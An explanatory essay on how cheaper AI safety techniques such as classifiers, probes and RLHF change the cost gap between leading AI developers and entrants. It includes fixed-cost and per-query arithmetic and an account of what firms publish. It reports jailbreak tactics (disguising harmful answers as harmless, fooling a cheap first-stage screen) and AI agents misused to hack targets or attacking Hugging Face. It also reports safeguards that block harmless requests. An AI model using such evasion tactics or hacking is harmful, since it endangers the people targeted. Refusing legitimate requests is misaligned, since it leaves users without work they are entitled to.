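# Do Cheaper AI Safety Techniques Widen or Narrow the Gap Between Incumbents and Entrants?

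## Who the firms are and what AI safety work consists of

AI safety work is the part of building an artificial intelligence system that aims to keep it from doing harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways its makers did not intend. The work takes money, computing power and skilled people's time, and research keeps making parts of it cheaper. Some expect small firms to gain most from the savings because safety costs weigh on them hardest, so a technique that halves the bill lets them meet a standard they could not otherwise afford. Others expect the largest firms to gain most because they have more of the engineers, computing power and users needed to put a new technique to work, and can spread a one-off expense over far more sales. Critics who say that safety rules protect the leading firms are relying on something like this second view.

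Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "gap". Two firms can differ in safety costs, model capability, model safety, or market share, and a cheaper technique won't necessarily change all of these gaps in the same direction. For example, a small developer that saves money on testing might spend it on making its model more capable, which would narrow its gap with the leaders in capability but not in safety.

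### Incumbents and entrants

An incumbent is a developer already at or near the frontier, the level of the most capable models, with large revenue, computing power and user traffic. The clear examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google. An entrant is a firm trying to reach or approach that position, and there are three kinds. A new closed developer trains its own model and sells access to it but keeps the trained parameters, called weights, private. An open-weight developer, such as the Chinese firms Moonshot and Z.ai, publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The third kind builds a product mainly on models that other firms trained, as Perplexity does in search and Cognition does in coding. Large companies also publish weights, including Meta and Xiaomi, and the research institute Epoch AI lists open models from OpenAI,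 Google and Alibaba.

Firms can change category quickly. Anthropic was a new closed developer not long ago. It was founded in 2021 and began selling access to Claude in early 2023, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI still earned nearly three dollars for every dollar Anthropic did, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI. It had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market debut in November, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was about $10 billion, according to an unnamed person familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

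OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently, so comparisons of their revenue are rough. Investors who applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI's numbers estimated its annualised revenue at $70 billion, when the September figure was nearer $50 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026).

Revenue drops steeply below Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports an analysis by The Information, a technology news outlet, of 34 AI startups with combined annual revenue of close to $80 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI took 89 percent of it, or roughly $70 billion. Perplexity, Cognition and the voice company ElevenLabs had each passed $500 million. The analysis leaves out Google and Meta because it covers only startups. Some incumbents are much richer than others. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus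 that some of its rivals for computing power have "significantly greater financial resources than us", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

Firms are much closer in capability than in revenue. In a May 2026 entry of *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many measures of a model's ability into one score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months earlier. The uncertainty ranges around all three scores overlap, so the average is more reliable than a comparison of any two models.

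The lag also varies with the date and the capability measured. Epoch AI estimated it at about three months in October 2025, and a year later at six to seven months for cyber capabilities alone. The cyber figure may matter more for safety costs, because hacking skill is one of the capabilities that oblige a developer to build expensive safeguards. All these estimates compare the best open model with the best closed one, and a typical entrant will be further behind.

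Open models can win a large share of use without much revenue because they are cheap. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, they processed more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April, but Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

### The kinds of safety work

AI safety work starts with training a model to behave safely. A pretrained model, one fresh from its first round of training, continues whatever text it receives and does not try to help or refuse anyone. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post written around the time of the first ChatGPT, when he led OpenAI's alignment work, lists the steps that OpenAI and its rivals used to change this. Staff collect prompts, people write good answers to them, and the developer trains the model on those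 answers. People then compare several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developer then trains the main model to score higher with the reward model, and people evaluate the result. This process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

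Firms test their systems before release. This includes red-teaming, in which they pay people or use programs to try to make a system misbehave so that they can find its weaknesses. The results can stop a launch. In autumn 2026, OpenAI pulled the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after deciding that it did not meet the company's safety standards, as Business Today reported.

Once a model is on sale, a safeguard classifier, a smaller model or detector that runs beside it, can screen users' questions and the model's answers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points to his company's very strict filtering of biology questions as evidence of good faith, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the filtering came at substantial cost.

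Developers also monitor how people use their systems, especially agents, which are AI systems that carry out long strings of actions such as writing and running code. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, that had manipulated its coding agent to try to break into about 30 targets and had succeeded in a few cases. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the case from the company's prospectus, in which Anthropic also warns that people may get around classifiers and monitoring, or that staff may accidentally switch them off.

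Security means protecting the weights from theft and, increasingly, keeping agents inside the systems where they are supposed to work. In 2026 swarms of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* lists the attack among the causes of that autumn's alarm. Amodei responded in part by promising outside audits, in which people who do not work for a developer check its claims. Anthropic would give third-party evaluators the same access to its models as its employees. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would do the same.

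A new closed developer has to do everything on this list. A firm building on someone else's model gets most of the training, and often classifiers, from its supplier, but it still has to test and monitor its own product. An open-weight developer can train and test as thoroughly as anyone, and after release it no longer has to guard its weights. But it cannot make the people who download its model run a classifier alongside it, monitor their agents, or leave the safety training in place. A cheaper classifier therefore helps an open-weight developer only to the extent that the people who host its model choose to use one.

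### The safety tax

The safety tax is what a developer gives up in money, computing power, speed or capability to make a system safer. Much of the literature calls it the alignment tax, alignment being the effort to make an AI system pursue what people intend. Writers often credit the idea to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI. According to Homo Deus Lab's unsigned web page *Alignment Tax*, he supposes that powerful but unaligned AI is possible and asks how much more time, computing power or capability an equally powerful aligned system would take. In a glossary entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, markovial and Dakara write that the word "tax" can mislead because developers often give up time or performance, not only money. In the best case, the tax is zero and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version.

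*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates costs that behave quite differently. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. Leike proposes measuring it in computing power: if the aligned model needs T percent more computation when answering to get back to the old score, the tax is T percent. A developer that must always generate two answers and keep the better one pays 100 percent. If it needs four answers on one task in ten, its computing bill is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original, a tax of 30 percent. (Leike's own figure for this case is 40 percent, which counts the first answer as if it were an extra.)

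A development tax is the cost of the code, human labellers, computing power and researchers needed to align a model. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with RLHF to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3 itself. He thought most of this cost did not depend on the model's size, so aligning a model one-tenth the size would have taken about the same effort. This is an insider's estimate from several years ago, unsupported by financial accounts, but if it is even roughly right, a small developer pays nearly as much as a large one from a much smaller budget.

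Safety work also delays deployment, which Leike calls the time-to-deployment tax. OpenAI took about nine months to turn pretrained GPT-3 into a finished model. Later it could produce a fairly good one within three months, because it could reuse much of its data and code. Leike warned against extrapolating from this speedup, because more capable models will at some point need different techniques, particularly for tasks that people struggle to judge.

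Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market where customers can switch suppliers easily. As an example, he cites OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with conservative safety restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, from much smaller companies, launched with fewer restrictions and spread more widely. Leike notes that the products differed in other ways too, so the case proves little about cause, but it does show that a safety tax can work against an incumbent when it doesn't apply to entrants.

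A high tax rate is easier to bear when the base is small and no customer is comparing prices. Suppose the alignment research for each new generation of models takes computing power worth 1 percent of that generation's development cost. A 1,000 percent tax on that research would raise the figure to only 11 percent. Leike thought a tax of ten or even a hundred times could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research themselves.

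### Cheaper safety or a larger safety budget

Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, published *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* in 2026. The post assumes that a developer will sacrifice only so much usefulness for safety. There are two ways to get more safety from such a developer. Better techniques provide more safety for each bit of usefulness lost. A larger safety budget means the developer agrees to lose more usefulness, whether by adopting another safeguard or, at the extreme, by holding back a model whose risks it cannot control.

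In principle, research that makes safety cheaper helps any firm willing to pay something for it. How much a firm will spend depends more on its position. Redwood argues that if extra capability brings diminishing returns, a stronger developer will spend more on safety because it has less to gain from rushing. By that reasoning, incumbents should have larger safety budgets. Redwood expects the effect to be weaker than this suggests, because advances leak between companies through products, new hires, gossip and hacking.

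Competition can also shrink a safety budget. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic dropped its pledge in 2026 to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. The article quotes an executive who said unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". In its prospectus, quoted by Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits.

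However, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Anews reported that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems are safe. Given what happened to the earlier pledge, it seems fair to discount this one somewhat.

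Redwood also says its model breaks down when a developer acts on safety because employees, auditors, legislators or the public press it to, as is often the case. These people may have their own ideas about what is safe, and the developer looks for the cheapest way to satisfy them, which may not be the technique that reduces risk most per dollar. It may choose a measure that outsiders can understand and verify over a better one. Making a good technique cheaper then does not guarantee that any firm, large or small, will adopt it.

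### Safety work that pays for itself

Some safety work makes a product better and so has a negative tax. RLHF is the standard example. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to pretrained models of similar size. Human evaluators even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a few worked examples in its prompt. Alignment training has also sometimes raised scores on standard benchmarks. The first InstructGPT, though, did worse than GPT-3 on some question-answering and translation tests, and mixing pretraining data back into training recovered most but not all of the loss.

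An entrant that wants customers will do work like this without a regulator forcing it to, and a cheaper method lowers the cost of having a product to sell at all. But the evidence covers only some kinds of safety work. As Leike points out, the comparison with GPT-3 leaves out content restrictions and other safety measures, and refusing legitimate requests may make a model less useful and offset savings elsewhere.

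In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became far more interested in the practice once candidates told them so. Amodei says customers sometimes have the same effect on rivals. He also says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for its mission, but he gives no figure. thezvi likes the recruiting story but suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want the job.

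## Fixed costs and per-use costs

RLHF may earn back what it costs, but much safety work does not. Some of the cost of safety work is fixed, and some grows with use. Developing and testing a safeguard classifier is a fixed cost, because the developer pays about the same whether its model answers a million questions a year or a trillion. Running the classifier is a per-use cost, because each question adds a little to the total. Research can make safety cheaper by lowering either cost, or by raising one to lower the other. These changes affect the gap between large and small firms differently.

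### The cost of safety per query

Let F be what a firm spends in a year on developing and testing its safeguards, q the number of queries it answers that year, and c what the safeguards cost to run on each query. The firm's unit safety cost is then

F/q + c

In a hypothetical example, an incumbent and an entrant each spend $1 million a year developing a safeguard that costs half a cent per query to run. The incumbent answers 10 billion queries a year and the entrant answers 100 million. The fixed cost is therefore 0.01 cents per query for the incumbent and 1 cent for the entrant, which brings their unit costs to 0.51 cents and 1.5 cents. The difference of 0.99 cents comes entirely from the fixed cost, because the running cost per query is the same for both firms.

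Now suppose research halves F for everyone. The unit costs fall to 0.505 cents and 1 cent, and the lower fixed cost halves the gap between them.

Suppose instead that F stays at $1 million and research cuts c from 0.5 cents to 0.1. Both firms save 0.4 cents per query, which brings unit costs to 0.11 cents for the incumbent and 1.1 cents for the entrant. The entrant's unit cost is now ten times the incumbent's, up from about three times, but the difference is still 0.99 cents. For competition on price, the difference matters more than the ratio, because a customer still saves 0.99 cents per query by choosing the incumbent if both firms pass their costs on.

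Many techniques raise F in order to lower c. If a technique adds ΔF to the yearly fixed cost and takes Δc off the cost of each query, it saves money only for a firm whose yearly volume exceeds ΔF/Δc. Suppose a new safeguard costs an extra $2 million a year and lowers c from 0.5 cents to 0.1. The threshold is $2 million divided by 0.4 cents, or 500 million queries. The incumbent adopts the safeguard because it would save $40 million a year on running costs, while the entrant does not because it would save only $400,000. The incumbent's unit cost drops to 0.13 cents and the entrant's stays at 1.5, so the difference grows from 0.99 to 1.37 cents even though neither firm's costs have gone up.

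The formula assumes that both firms face the same F. Leike guesses that most development cost does not depend on model size, which supports this assumption, but he adds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the higher cost of a larger model justifies more alignment effort, such as a bigger team. Incumbents probably choose to spend more, which makes the cost gap smaller than the formula predicts. The extra spending presumably makes their models safer, so part of the cost gap becomes a safety gap.

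### How Anthropic's classifiers became cheaper

Anthropic's safeguard classifiers are the best-documented case of a falling safety cost. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, and they focus on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original version. One classifier checked the user's prompt, and another checked the answer as the main model produced it and could cut it off partway. To build them, the team wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples from the rules, and trained small versions of Claude on the examples. This development work is a fixed cost, as is the $95,000 that Anthropic paid to outsiders who attacked an early version.

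The per-use cost was 23.7 percent of the main model's inference cost, the cost of the computing used to answer queries. Sharma and colleagues estimated this figure by applying Anthropic's published price per token for each model to a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The exchanges averaged 19,323 input tokens (words or pieces of words) and 607 output tokens. About 97 percent of the text the classifiers had to process was user input, which the main model had already processed once.

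An early prototype in the 2025 work used classifiers as large as the model they guarded, and a later version used a smaller, cheaper one. Sharma and colleagues found that detection improved with both the size of the classifier and the amount of training data. A developer can therefore make up for a small classifier to some extent by spending more on data, accepting a higher fixed cost in exchange for a lower cost per use.

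*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of changes, starting with a classifier that checks each answer together with the question that prompted it. Attackers had learned to disguise harmful answers so that they looked innocent on their own, for example by having the model call a chemical a food flavouring. The new classifier stopped more attacks but needed 50 percent more computing than the previous generation.

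The team then put a cheap classifier in front of the expensive one to screen all traffic and pass on anything suspicious. The cheap classifier can be over-cautious, because a false alarm only triggers a second check, which the user never notices. In an earlier study of the same idea, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculated the total cost as that of the first stage plus f times that of the second, where f is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. In the 2026 system, the first stage cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. The total is therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the second stage would cost on all traffic. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of that total, which matches the share that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give.

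The two-stage system used 5.4 times less computing than the classifier it replaced. An updated second-stage classifier alone would have cut computing by a factor of three, partly because of a newer Claude model and better engineering. A firm that copied the two-stage design without those improvements would save less.

Most of the remaining cost came from the cheap screen, so the team replaced it with a probe. While a language model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations and normally discards them. A probe is a very small classifier that uses these numbers to score how likely the exchange is to be harmful. Because the main model has already done most of the computation, the probe adds almost none. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier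 with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

In the finished system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. If the previous generation uses 100 units of computing, the single classifier that checks questions and answers together uses 150, the two-stage version 27.8 and the finished system 3.5. The fortyfold saving in the paper's abstract is relative to the single classifier, and the saving relative to the previous generation is about 29-fold.

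A range of 1 to 5 percent is a safer estimate of what classifiers add to inference costs than 1 percent alone, and even 5 percent is a large fall from 23.7. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a figure of roughly 1 percent, and dividing 23.7 percent by 29 gives a similar figure, 0.8 percent. But the 1 percent is for the system "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic", while the 23.7 percent was for a Sonnet model. Sonnet models are cheaper to run, so the same classifier adds a larger percentage to their cost. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that classifiers were close to 5 percent of total inference costs in some models, but he did not name the models or the classifier version.

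Google DeepMind developed a similar design for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note that monitoring every exchange with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of serving users. They used a probe for most inputs and a full language model only when the probe was uncertain. This combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost.

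Their research also lowered the fixed cost. Probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, and training on long inputs cost more than ten times as much, so the team designed probes that learn from short inputs and still work on long ones.

Training a probe can take very little computing. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes a probe for a small open model, Qwen3-4B, that took six hours to train on one graphics processor.

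The rest of the fixed cost is people, data, testing and the engineering that connects a detector to a live service. That engineering also affects safety. Sharma and colleagues found that a bug during the 2025 tests let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A probe works only on the model whose activations it was built for, so a developer pays much of this fixed cost again with each new model.

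A more recent method, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), reuses the main model's work in another way. It adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking the model to assess how safe the conversation was. The conversation is still in memory, so the extra cost is the instruction and a few tokens of reply. With 1 percent false positives, the method caught 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. It needs no separate classifier, which should keep the fixed cost low. But the quality of the assessment depends on the model, so a firm with a weaker model would get a weaker monitor for the same money.

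Ready-made defences avoid most of the fixed cost but tend to cost more to run. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares several on the same conversations. All of them added input tokens, and SmoothLLM and Llama Guard added the most overhead. A small firm that uses a ready-made defence is therefore likely to have a low F and a high c, while a large firm that builds its own can have the reverse.

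### An invented example with two computing bills

In this example, an incumbent spends $10 billion a year on inference and an entrant spends $50 million. Both start with the old classifiers, which add 23.7 percent to their inference bills and, for simplicity, have no fixed cost. A new method costs $20 million a year to develop and maintain, and adds 1 percent to the bill. All the numbers except the 23.7 percent and the 1 percent are invented.

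The incumbent would pay $20 million plus $100 million, or 1.2 percent of its inference bill, instead of the $2.37 billion it used to pay. The entrant would pay $20 million plus $0.5 million, or 41 percent of its bill, so it keeps the old method at $11.85 million. The break-even bill is $20 million divided by the 22.7 percentage points saved, or about $88 million. A firm with a smaller bill is better off with the old method.

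Now suppose the incumbent publishes enough about the method for the entrant to copy it for $2 million a year. The entrant would pay $2.5 million, or 5 percent of its bill.

| | Incumbent's burden | Entrant's burden | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the old method | 23.7% | 23.7% | 0 points |
| New method costs each firm $20 million a year | 1.2% | 23.7% (keeps the old method) | 22.5 points |
| New method costs the entrant $2 million a year | 1.2% | 5% | 3.8 points |

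Burden here means a firm's safety cost as a share of its inference bill, and the gap is the difference between the two firms' burdens. Publication cuts the entrant's burden by almost four-fifths compared with the start, yet the gap is wider than it was when both firms paid 23.7 percent. The burden is the relevant measure for whether small firms can afford to be safe, while the gap is relevant to whether safety costs put them at a disadvantage on price. People can disagree about whether cheaper safety "helps entrants" because they are using different measures.

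The result does not depend much on the 1 percent. If the new method adds 5 percent, as Amodei's figure suggests it might for some models, the incumbent pays 5.2 percent and the break-even bill rises to about $107 million. The $20 million matters far more, and no developer has published an actual figure for it.

The entrant's bill is realistic. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025, or about $51 million a year, and that Z.ai spent $9 million in the first half of that year. Both figures come from the companies' share-listing documents. Epoch AI also estimates, from press reports of Anthropic's finances, that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion in 2025, but calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative. At Z.ai's rate of about $18 million a year, even the $2 million version of the new method would cost 12 percent of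 the bill.

These accounts also show that inference spending may be the wrong baseline for measuring safeguard costs. Z.ai spent $183 million on computing for research and development in the same six months, about twenty times its inference bill, and $312 million in total. The old classifiers would have cost it roughly $2 million, or 0.7 percent of its total spending. On Epoch AI's estimates, they would have cost Anthropic 23.7 percent of its inference spending, which is about $640 million, or 6.6 percent of its total expenses. An expensive per-use safeguard therefore takes up a larger share of total spending at the firm with many users, and that firm gains more when the safeguard becomes cheaper. An entrant still spending mostly on research has little reason to care about the per-use cost c, and more reason to care about the fixed cost F.

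### Capability loss

A safeguard can also make the product worse without raising computing costs. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests, and some systems pass suspicious requests to a weaker model. This capability loss is a third kind of cost, and it grows with use, so it behaves more like the per-use cost c than the fixed cost F.

The early prototype of Anthropic's classifiers refused about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic, a rate too high for a commercial product. The improved 2025 version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and the 2026 system refused 0.05 percent of queries. Anthropic describes this as an 87 percent drop, but that comparison is generous. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also measured the older design in use and found that it refused only 0.073 percent, which makes the drop about a third.

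The loss of usefulness from safeguards is easier to see in Anthropic's more recent models. In September 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to registered partners. The two have identical weights, but Anthropic's own results table put Fable 5.1 behind by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of how well AI agents complete command-line tasks, according to paddo (2026) in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a developer's blog. Fable's cyber safeguards caused the gap, although the tasks had nothing to do with cyberattacks. The earlier Fable 5 also had safeguards that interfered with harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* says that a reporter who typed "What is protein?" shortly after its launch was moved to a weaker model, though the question later got a normal answer.

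Leike prices such losses by the extra computing needed to offset them. This works for some losses but not for refusals, because more computing can't turn a refusal into an answer. The cost of a refusal is whatever the customer would have paid for the answer.

This cost can fall too. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards produce 60 percent fewer false positives. The company attributed part of the improvement to a change in its rules, which now let customers use the model to find software vulnerabilities but not to write attacks that exploit them. So some of the reduction came from allowing more uses rather than from better detection.

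A safeguard probably does not reduce the value of every firm's product by the same share. If it did, capability loss would leave the difference between firms unchanged, just as c does. Safeguards against hacking remove the most capability from models that are good at hacking, and an entrant whose model is further behind may not need them yet. Capability loss may therefore be the one safety cost that falls more heavily on incumbents.

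### Costly safeguards for the riskiest tasks

A developer can limit both computing costs and capability loss by applying its most expensive safeguards only where a mistake would be serious. The two-stage classifier limits computing costs this way, and the same arithmetic applies to much more expensive measures, such as having several models check every step an agent takes. If a measure makes a task 50 times as expensive, using it on every task would ruin the business, but using it on 0.2 percent of tasks raises the average cost by 9.8 percent (0.002 × 49).

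The saving depends on sorting tasks accurately. If the sorting flags 2 percent of tasks instead of 0.2 percent, the average cost rises by 98 percent. A good sorter takes data and testing to build, so it is a fixed cost with its own break-even volume. An entrant can start with a crude rule, such as treating every action on a customer's live servers as risky, but this flags more tasks and leaves the entrant with a higher c. A firm with a narrow product may avoid this problem because it has fewer kinds of task to sort.

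Sorting also gives attackers a new target. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers can bypass the stronger second stage if they get the weak first stage to classify a prompt as harmless with high confidence. They had not tested their own probes against people trying to fool them. The later Anthropic system held up well in such tests, but Kramár and colleagues found that their own techniques did not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

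## What developers publish and what they keep

In the invented example, publication cut the entrant's cost of adopting a new safeguard by 90%. A rival's actual saving depends on what the developer publishes.

A leading developer keeps the whole saving from a cheaper safety technique if the technique is excludable, meaning the developer can stop rivals from using it. Otherwise, some of the saving reaches rivals that did not pay for the research, a benefit called a spillover.

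Most safety techniques have some parts that a developer can keep competitors from using and some that it can't. A safeguard classifier starts with an idea and a recipe, meaning the formulas, settings and order of steps that make the idea work. Its makers then need a written policy on what to block, training data, the classifier's weights, and records of past attacks to test it on. Some designs also need access to the internals of the model they protect. The owner can publish any of these and keep the rest, so openness is better judged part by part than for the technique as a whole.

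### What the 2026 classifier paper gives away

The 2026 paper on Anthropic's classifiers by Cunningham and colleagues is a good test because it describes a system for commercial use in unusual detail. Neither the paper nor Anthropic's summary of the work announces a release of the classifiers, the written rules, the synthetic training data or the red-team records.

| Part | What an outsider gets | What Anthropic keeps |
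|---|---|---|
| Idea | All of it: a cheap probe screens everything and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier | Nothing |
| Recipe | Training formulas, settings, failed alternatives, the method for setting thresholds | Details of the engineering that made the classifiers faster |
| Written policy | The subject and an example | The full rules |
| Training data | How the team generated it | The data |
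| Weights | Which models the team started from | The finished classifiers and probe |
| Attack records | Totals, success rates, descriptions of two types of attack | About 7,000 test exchanges and the attacks that worked |
| Protected model's internals | The fact that the probe reads every layer of the model | Claude's activations |

The recipe is probably the most valuable thing in the second column. For example, a probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. The team's published solution, which a rival could copy, was to average the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and weight each position in training in proportion to exp(z), where z is the averaged score. A position with a score of 2 therefore counts about 55 times as much as one with a score of −2, so the probe doesn't learn to treat the harmless opening of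 a harmful exchange as suspicious.

A rival could also skip the experiments that failed. Cunningham and colleagues report that probes reading fewer layers always did worse, that training on more than about a quarter of the data brought no improvement, and that saving activations to storage took far longer than recomputing them. Each result saves a rival some researchers' time and computing, which are part of the fixed cost F. The team gives much less detail about its engineering. It stresses that improvements to its software pipeline mattered but does not explain what they were.

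The team set the thresholds so that each classifier would refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. Anyone can tune a classifier to the same refusal rate on the same conversations, so a rival can check that its copy raises as few false alarms as Anthropic's. But the team used a private set of red-team exchanges to measure how many attacks got through, so a rival has no comparable way to check that its copy stops as many.

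Releasing the weights would give other firms limited help. They could not use the probe, because it works only on Claude. The second-stage classifier reads ordinary text and could in principle guard any model. But it is a further-trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic sells, so releasing it would mean releasing something close to a commercial product. Attackers could also practise against it in private for as long as they liked.

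The written rules, by contrast, would be useful to any developer. Anthropic gives only an example: Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the group most tightly controlled under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An entrant can write its own rules, but it would need people who know which details matter to someone building a weapon.

Some outsiders get more than the published paper. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research group FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of the system, and they gave bounty hunters sample questions and marking criteria. A developer can therefore give testers access under terms that limit how they use it, while still excluding competitors.

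Incumbents also benefit from spillovers. The 2026 paper compares its design with one that OpenAI had already described in its system cards, the documents developers publish with new models to report their tests and safeguards. According to the GPT-5 card, a fast first classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines those that are. Cunningham and colleagues also say that their training formula is closely related to earlier work on probes by McKenzie and colleagues. Anthropic could use all of this for free, just as an entrant can use Anthropic's paper.

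### How much the large developers publish

Large developers publish a good deal of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,178 papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025, of which 383 came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and 795 from six American universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the universities, so what the companies choose to publish has a large effect on what everyone else knows.

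An earlier and narrower count shows which topics the companies chose. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents. They sorted the papers by topic:

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
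| Interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) | 19 |
| Robustness, including resistance to attack | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Other topics | 11 |

None of the 80 papers was about controlling AI systems that a developer does not trust. The largest group, on training with human feedback, also has the clearest commercial payoff, since this training makes a chatbot more useful. These counts leave out unpublished work, so companies may be neglecting a topic with few papers or keeping their work on it private.

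The evidence on whether companies are publishing less is indirect, because it covers all of AI research. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), the industry-funded share of AI papers has fallen by 14 percent since 2020. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had dropped notably by 2024. Industry papers document their methods more fully than before.

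Companies' share of papers can fall while their output holds steady if universities publish more. Companies may also have moved their work to their own websites. Top conferences matter less than they did for Big Tech's visibility, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large research database, and had to collect them from the company's site. They still think companies increasingly keep findings internal. That seems plausible, but the counts alone don't establish it for safety research.

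The mix of topics has changed more clearly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that more than half of safety papers from companies and universities combined were about understanding models in 2020. By 2025 that share had fallen to about a third, while the combined share for robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling had grown from 18 to 60 percent. Some of the yearly shares are unstable because they are based on fewer than 50 papers. But if the shift is real, more of the field now works on defences, where papers are most likely to leave out something needed to use the method.

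Paper counts also miss what companies learn from their users. Strauss and colleagues list four kinds of information that only the companies have: logs of user conversations, reports of safety incidents, fine-tuning data and algorithms, and internal test results. Of the companies' papers, 4 percent covered high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses, compared with 6 percent of the universities' papers.

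Companies do disclose some incidents. By early 2025 Anthropic had reported that people were using Claude to commit recruitment fraud, write malware and run networks of fake accounts for political influence. It later disclosed the hacking campaign against about 30 targets. An entrant can learn from such reports what to look out for, but to build a detector it would also need examples of the conversations, which are in the companies' logs.

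### Why a leader would publish, and why it would not

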